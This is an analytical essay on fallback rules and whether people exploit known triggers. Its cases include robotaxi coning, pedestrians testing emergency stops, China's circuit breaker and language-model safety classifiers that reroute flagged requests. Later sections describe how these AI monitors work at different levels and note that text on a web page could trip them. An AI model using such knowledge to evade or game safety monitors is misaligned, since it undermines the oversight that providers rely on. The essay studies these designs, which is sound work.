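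Suppose each needless retreat keeps the delivery robot waiting for ten rounds and loses 60 points. A single alarm justifies a retreat if another round of exposure would lose more than about 1,330 points. After two alarms, the threshold is about 29 points. The robot can wait for a second alarm if the fault is a worn tyre that wastes 40 points a round, but it must retreat at the first if the fault could injure someone in the next round. If the robot could wait for one round and then check again, a needless retreat would lose only 6 points and the single-alarm threshold would fall to about 133.

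Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues provide evidence from the patient end of this range. Their formula for stopping and restarting a simulated robot arm gives the highest false-alarm rate at which a monitor still pays for itself:

*f*\* = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (saving per failure / cost per false alarm)

where *p* is the share of runs that fail. On one set of tasks, 13.7% of runs failed. A monitor that looked for lack of progress caught 88% of these failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. If a reset costs 1 unit and a typical successful run 0.1, early stopping saved about 0.08 units per failure, counting the ones it missed, while a false alarm cost 1.24. The highest affordable false-alarm rate was therefore 1.0%, and the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%.

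None of the real monitors in the study showed a clear advantage over never intervening on the two strong policies. Every failure was a timeout, so missing one did little harm. When a policy was deliberately weakened until it failed in 34% of runs, one monitor was worth using. Replacing the restart with a short scripted recovery cut the net loss from acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but not enough to make the monitors worthwhile on the strong policies.

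Even in these tasks, a monitor can wait too long. In 52 of one policy's 66 failures, the researchers found no point from which carrying on had a good enough chance of success. In the other 14, the last such point typically came around step 44 of 220. A monitor that gathers evidence until step 133 may be very accurate by then, but it is usually too late to save the run.

The choice between immediate and patient switching therefore depends on the consequences of switching needlessly or too late. Immediate switching is right when one missed hazard is irreversible and the fallback causes little disruption, while patience is right when harm builds up slowly and the alarms are noisy. If the hazard is irreversible and the fallback is very disruptive, neither rule is satisfactory, and the designer needs a better monitor or a less disruptive first response. For example, a robot that slows down at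 the first alarm and stops at the second gains time to collect evidence while giving up little work.

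## Whether people change their behaviour once they know the rule

Planning for reactions is worthwhile only if people react. If drivers behave the same way whatever the robot does, policy regret equals ordinary regret, and long trials of each policy waste time. Real cases are hard to judge because people who change their behaviour after an operator adopts a rule may have other reasons. A case is most convincing when people knew what would trigger the fallback, acted on that knowledge and had no other likely reason for what they did.

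### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel stopped driverless cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two masked members running up to an empty car on a hill and setting a cone on it. The car's side lights flashed, and it would not move until somebody removed the cone. The group had done this dozens of times in a few months.

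In a video quoted by Fortune (2023), the group also told viewers how to stop a car themselves, asking them to find a cone, place it gently on the bonnet and make sure the car was empty. The campaign came just before a hearing where the California Public Utilities Commission was to decide whether Cruise and Waymo could expand their services. A Mission Local reporter went out with the group one night and saw them stop a Waymo and a Cruise within 45 minutes. Members knew from experience that company staff could arrive to free a car in as little as ten minutes.

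This is the clearest evidence that people change their behaviour once they know the rule. The activists knew the trigger, said publicly why they were using it, and saw the cars stop at once. A cone would delay a human driver only until they got out and removed it. The group also found other uses for the fallback. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reproduces a post about trapping human drivers by stalling a Cruise car at each end of a block. Waymo called the campaign "vandalism", and the commission approved the expansion in August.

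The episode shows that some people will exploit a known trigger, but it is weak evidence of how many would. The two companies had between 200 and 400 cars on the streets at a time, and even a hundred conings in three months would have been only about one a day across both fleets. The motive was also political, so the number might have fallen after the vote.

Other people have stopped robotaxis to reach the passenger. In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number, KQED reports. According to Hoodline (2026), Waymo has told riders that it won't remotely order a car to leave while someone is standing nearby, a rule that protects that person but makes the passenger less safe. These incidents are weaker evidence than the cones, because nobody established whether the men knew the rule or would have treated a taxi with a driver differently.

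### Pedestrians and cars that yield

The best-known prediction about how people will react to driverless cars comes from Adam Millard-Ball, who in 2018 modelled a pedestrian and a car as players in a game of chicken. Each wants to go first, and the worst outcome for both is a collision. A pedestrian usually gives way to a human driver, who might be drunk or distracted. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, when Millard-Ball replaced the driver with a car that was certain to follow the law, the pedestrian crossed first. His model, which he had not tested on a street, suggests that driverless cars will be slow in cities because pedestrians will cross in front of them whenever they like.

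In *Interact or counteract?*, De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues (2022) question whether the game of chicken is the right model. They argue that people care less about winning than about avoiding a stalemate in which neither side knows who should go. If so, letting the other side go first is the second-best outcome, so a pedestrian has less to gain from pushing in.

Researchers filmed two automated shuttles on a 1.2-kilometre route in Oslo and coded how pedestrians and cyclists behaved around them. They found little evidence of bullying and very little change over time. This is some of the better evidence against people changing their behaviour once they know the rule, because the researchers looked for change over time. But the shuttles failed to give way at pedestrian crossings in 26 to 50% of interactions, so pedestrians could hardly have learned that they always yielded.

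In interviews for the same project, cyclists in Oslo reported becoming somewhat less considerate towards the shuttles. Pedestrians in Oslo did not report this, nor did either group in Kongsberg. *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* analysed earlier video from France and Greece and found that people left shuttles as much room as they could, though cyclists rode close where the street was too narrow for them to keep their distance.

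Waymo's cars don't always yield either. A Washington Post columnist recorded more than a dozen in one week that failed to stop for him at a marked crossing, according to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. Waymo told him that its software predicts whether a pedestrian will cross. The cars have also become more assertive, and will now cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Millard-Ball's prediction is about a car that people know will stop, so San Francisco is a poor test of it.

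Studies of first encounters can't show whether people change their behaviour once they know the rule, because the participants have had no time to learn it. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) disguised a driver as a car seat and recorded how 67 people dealt with the apparently empty car. Most interactions went smoothly. The literature review in *Wait or cross?* (2026) includes a virtual-reality experiment in which 60 people hesitated before crossing in front of automated cars, and an Australian survey in which 493 people said they would be more willing to cross in front of an automated car than in front of a human driver. Both findings could be right if people are cautious at first and grow bolder with experience.

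In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a vehicle that didn't always yield. Whenever a collision was possible, it chose at random every half-second between full speed and half speed, so pedestrians couldn't be certain that it would slow down. The earlier 1-in-20 calculation relies on this kind of commitment, but this vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second. A passenger could stop it immediately by releasing a switch, and the participants knew that the passenger would step in if they were in danger.

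The 27 participants made 20 crossings each, and the passenger had to make three emergency stops. The participants who caused these stops all said they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. The vehicle's random threat did little to deter them because they knew the passenger was a more reliable fallback.

The other crossings are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Participants behaved as though a collision or near miss were only as bad as a three-second delay, whereas the vehicle's controller had assumed 100 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that confidence in the passenger may explain part of this, but the vehicle was also too slow to do much harm. The passenger was on board for every crossing, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

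### Drivers who cut in

Drivers who know that robotaxis brake reliably might cut in front of them more closely. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used recordings made by Waymo's cars to compare 706 lane changes in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres for Waymos and 9.57 metres for human-driven cars. The difference was about the same when they compared only cases with similar speeds.

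The difference is real, but its cause is uncertain. Some drivers may deliberately exploit the car's caution, while others may have correctly judged that it will brake. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could also arise because Waymos keep more space in front of them, which gives other drivers more room to move in. The closest cut-ins, with gaps under 5 metres, were less common in front of Waymos, at 9.1% compared with 14.4%. The recordings don't show whether the same drivers became bolder over time.

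A comparison of more and less cautious cars bears more directly on the question. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, studied Waymo and Lyft cars at junctions where every approach had a stop sign. They estimated from moment to moment which vehicle would arrive first. Human drivers who were due to arrive second went first more often with Lyft's cars, which were the more cautious of the two. These drivers may have sped up to take the automated car's turn.

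One would expect this if drivers exploit caution. However, Lyft's data came from Palo Alto and Waymo's from six other cities, so the drivers and roads differed. A car that slows down early will also lose its turn to drivers who are behaving as usual. Passengers in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complain that cautious driving lets other cars cut in, but their accounts don't show whether those drivers were exploiting the caution or driving as usual.

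*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) shows how easily an apparent reaction can mislead. When the researchers increased the share of automated trucks in a driving simulator, the time that drivers spent less than one second behind the vehicle ahead fell from 13.9% to 7.7% of their following time, so the trucks seemed to have made them more careful.

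The totals changed only because the drivers were following trucks more often, and people leave more room behind a truck. When following cars, they spent 28.3% of the time at gaps of less than 1.5 seconds, compared with 13.2% when following trucks. Neither figure changed significantly as automated trucks became more common, so the totals alone would have wrongly suggested a change in behaviour.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

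A stock-market circuit breaker is a fallback for a whole market, because it stops trading when prices move too far. China introduced one on 1 January 2016, tied to the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. A move of 5% in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% stopped it for the rest of the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% in about 130 minutes of trading. After the 15-minute halt, it fell to 7% in about seven more minutes, more than seven times as fast. On 7 January, the index passed both thresholds within half an hour of the opening, including the halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, saying it had had a "magnet effect", meaning that some investors traded early as the threshold approached and so brought the halt closer.

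The effect can occur without panic. Suppose an investor expects to gain 0.5% by waiting if the market stays open, but to lose 4% if a halt prevents a sale until the next day. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a halt is below 0.5/4.5, or about 11%. Above that, selling at once is better. Each sale lowers the price and raises the chance of a halt, so selling becomes the better choice for more investors. China's two thresholds were also close together, so during the 15-minute halt every investor could see that a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day.

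The regulator's explanation is plausible, but investors had other reasons to sell on both days. On 4 January, news about manufacturing was weak, and a ban on share sales by large investors was due to expire later that week. On 7 January, the central bank set a lower value for the yuan. Share prices kept falling after the suspension, which suggests the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the decline. It may still have caused the rush between 5% and 7%, but two days are too few to tell.

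Research on other markets gives mixed results. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that traders may sell earlier when a trading halt is near. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, presents a more recent model in which a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold that triggers it. These models show that the effect is possible, but they don't show that it is common.

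Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz found that traders in New York sped up before a halt in October 1997, which fits the theory, but the evidence comes from a single day. A 2003 study of daily price limits on individual shares in Taiwan used far more data and found that prices accelerated strongly towards the upper limit. The evidence of acceleration towards the lower limit was weak, so the rush was mostly to buy. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into a short auction instead of closing for the day.

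The Spanish result suggests that traders have less reason to hurry when the fallback is brief. American experience in March 2020 is consistent with this. The market fell 7% on four days that month, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. It did not reach the next threshold, 13%, on any of those days. But the American thresholds were six points apart, so a rush as large as China's would not have reached the second one.

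### Request, conversation or account

Language-model companies also use fallbacks, and their users can learn how these work. Anthropic's Fable models use classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to check every request for offensive cybersecurity, biology that could have harmful uses, and a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models. When a check flags a request, a less capable Opus model usually answers it, and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the conversation then stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation.

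According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the same arrangement applies one level down, where Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 5 or Opus 4.8, depending on the subject. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so text that the user didn't write can trigger the fallback. A stranger could therefore use a web page to trigger it, much as a cone on the bonnet can stop a driverless car, though Anthropic doesn't report that anyone has done this.

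When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, a monitor sent some high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2 and also tracked the risk from each account over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that serious cyberattacks are sustained campaigns, so a pattern of requests reveals more than a single request.

Legitimate security work can look similar. On a deliberately difficult test set, only 37% of the prompts and 24% of the responses that the monitor flagged belonged in the risky categories. The figures for ordinary traffic could be quite different. OpenAI called account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained" and let security professionals keep their access by verifying their identity. It said in *Cyber Safety* that it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases.

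By November 2026 it had done so only in part. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that either a single request or a high volume of recent risky activity can trigger extra checks. After a high volume of such activity, the checks may run for a time on every request from the account, whatever its subject. The user waits longer for an answer and can choose a faster, weaker model, but Codex doesn't switch models without telling them. This is milder than rerouting the whole account.

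The rules are stricter for businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says suspicious activity can lead to a temporary suspension, and mentions a seven-day period. If the business labels each of its users, OpenAI can suspend a single user after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. Businesses whose data OpenAI doesn't retain also face blocks on individual requests.

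| What the fallback covers | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One request | A false alarm spoils only one answer | It can't respond to a pattern across many requests |
| The rest of the conversation | It covers follow-up questions on the same subject | Later, harmless questions also go to the weaker model |
| The account | It can respond to a long campaign | It affects unrelated work, and a banned user may return under another name |
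| The organisation | It works when the company can't tell users apart | One user's activity can cost everybody access |

When a fallback covers more of a user's activity, a false alarm does more harm. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of a user's requests, at random. If the fallback covers only the flagged request, the weaker model answers 1% of requests. If it covers the rest of a 20-request conversation and the user never switches back, the weaker model answers about 10%. If a single flag suspended the account for a week, a user who made 50 requests a day would get an average of two days' use between suspensions. Account-level action therefore needs much more evidence, and OpenAI's thresholds depend on repeated activity.

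The unit a rule applies to also changes what users have reason to do. With a request-level rule, a refusal doesn't affect the next attempt. With an account-level rule, even honest users have a reason to avoid questions that might look suspicious, or to verify their identity. An organisation-level rule gives businesses a reason to label their users, because the labels protect everyone else from a suspension. These are predictions from the incentives, as none of the companies' pages reports how users responded.

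### The hidden fallback in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with one fallback that users could not see. The model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety, disclosed that some requests about advanced AI development would go to a less capable model. AI researchers objected, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The next day, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that software using the model would receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

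The critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company worried about AI speeding up its own development should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else use it. Anthropic kept the restriction. It said its terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems, and that it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up with American chips and software. It also said the restriction didn't affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work.

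A hidden trigger is harder to get around because people don't know when it applies, but honest users can't adapt to it either. A researcher who received a poor answer from the weaker model might have blamed Fable 5, or relied on the answer without knowing that a better one was available. People who had read the system card knew that a hidden fallback existed but not when it was active, so they couldn't tell whether a disappointing answer came from the weaker model.

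When a fallback is visible, users can report mistakes, and Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the safeguards. Someone with bad intentions also learns that the check was triggered, a drawback Anthropic accepted in June. The fallback for AI development is still visible, although flagged requests to Fable on that subject now go to Opus 5.

### A charge for some refusals

Anthropic wrote one billing rule explicitly with users' responses in mind. If a check stops a request before the model has produced any output, the user normally pays nothing. Anthropic still charges for requests stopped by the checks for biology, AI development and distillation (here, attempts to extract the model's reasoning), "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards".

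In an invented example, the checks stop 99 of every 100 hostile requests. An attacker then pays for one request per success if refusals are free, and for 100 if Anthropic charges for them. An honest user who is wrongly flagged once in 1,000 requests would pay for that one refusal. The charge therefore falls mainly on people who trigger the checks repeatedly, as long as false alarms are rare. Anthropic says it chose the categories in which its false-alarm rates were lowest as of September 2026.

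The charge would do little to deter a well-funded attacker. The rule shows that Anthropic expects a reaction, but it isn't evidence that one occurs, and the company has published no figures on whether attacks became less frequent.

### Data that would show a reaction

The main disagreement is over how far the evidence from the cones generalises. The activists wanted the car to stop, could be almost certain that it would, and needed only a cone. Pedestrians in Oslo showed little reaction to a shuttle that often failed to yield, and they had at most a few seconds to gain. The participants who tested the emergency stop were also confident that the fallback would work. These cases suggest that people exploit a trigger when it is reliable, easy to set off and useful to them, but they are too few and too different from one another to establish a general rule. People reacting to the rule is still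 only one of several possible explanations for close cut-ins and for China's halts.

An experiment can separate them by changing only the rule. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) uses data from a simulator in which people met automated cars with three driving styles at a junction. One style always yielded, and another imitated human drivers. The automated car matched its speed to the participant's so that both arrived at about the same time, which gave everyone a similar chance to go first. But a short session can't show what people would learn over several months.

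The operator of the delivery robot could run a longer test on real streets. It would randomly assign each district one of two rules, wait for drivers to get used to them, and then compare how often the road was busy under each rule. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%, it would need about 1,100 rounds under each rule if the rounds were independent. Because the same drivers pass repeatedly, it would need more rounds, spread over many districts. Records of individual drivers would also help it distinguish changes in drivers' behaviour from changes in who is on the road.

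Exchanges can't easily assign circuit breakers at random, but researchers can compare trading at the same distance from a threshold before and after an exchange moves it. If prices move faster only near the new threshold, bad news is unlikely to be the cause.

Language-model companies already hold the data they need to measure how users respond to a fallback. Their classifiers score requests, and requests just above the threshold trigger the fallback but should otherwise be much like those just below it. A company could compare what the two groups of users do next and measure how many switch back, try again or leave. It could repeat the comparison for fallbacks that cover one request, a conversation or an account, to find out whether a broader fallback deters misuse or mainly drives away honest users.
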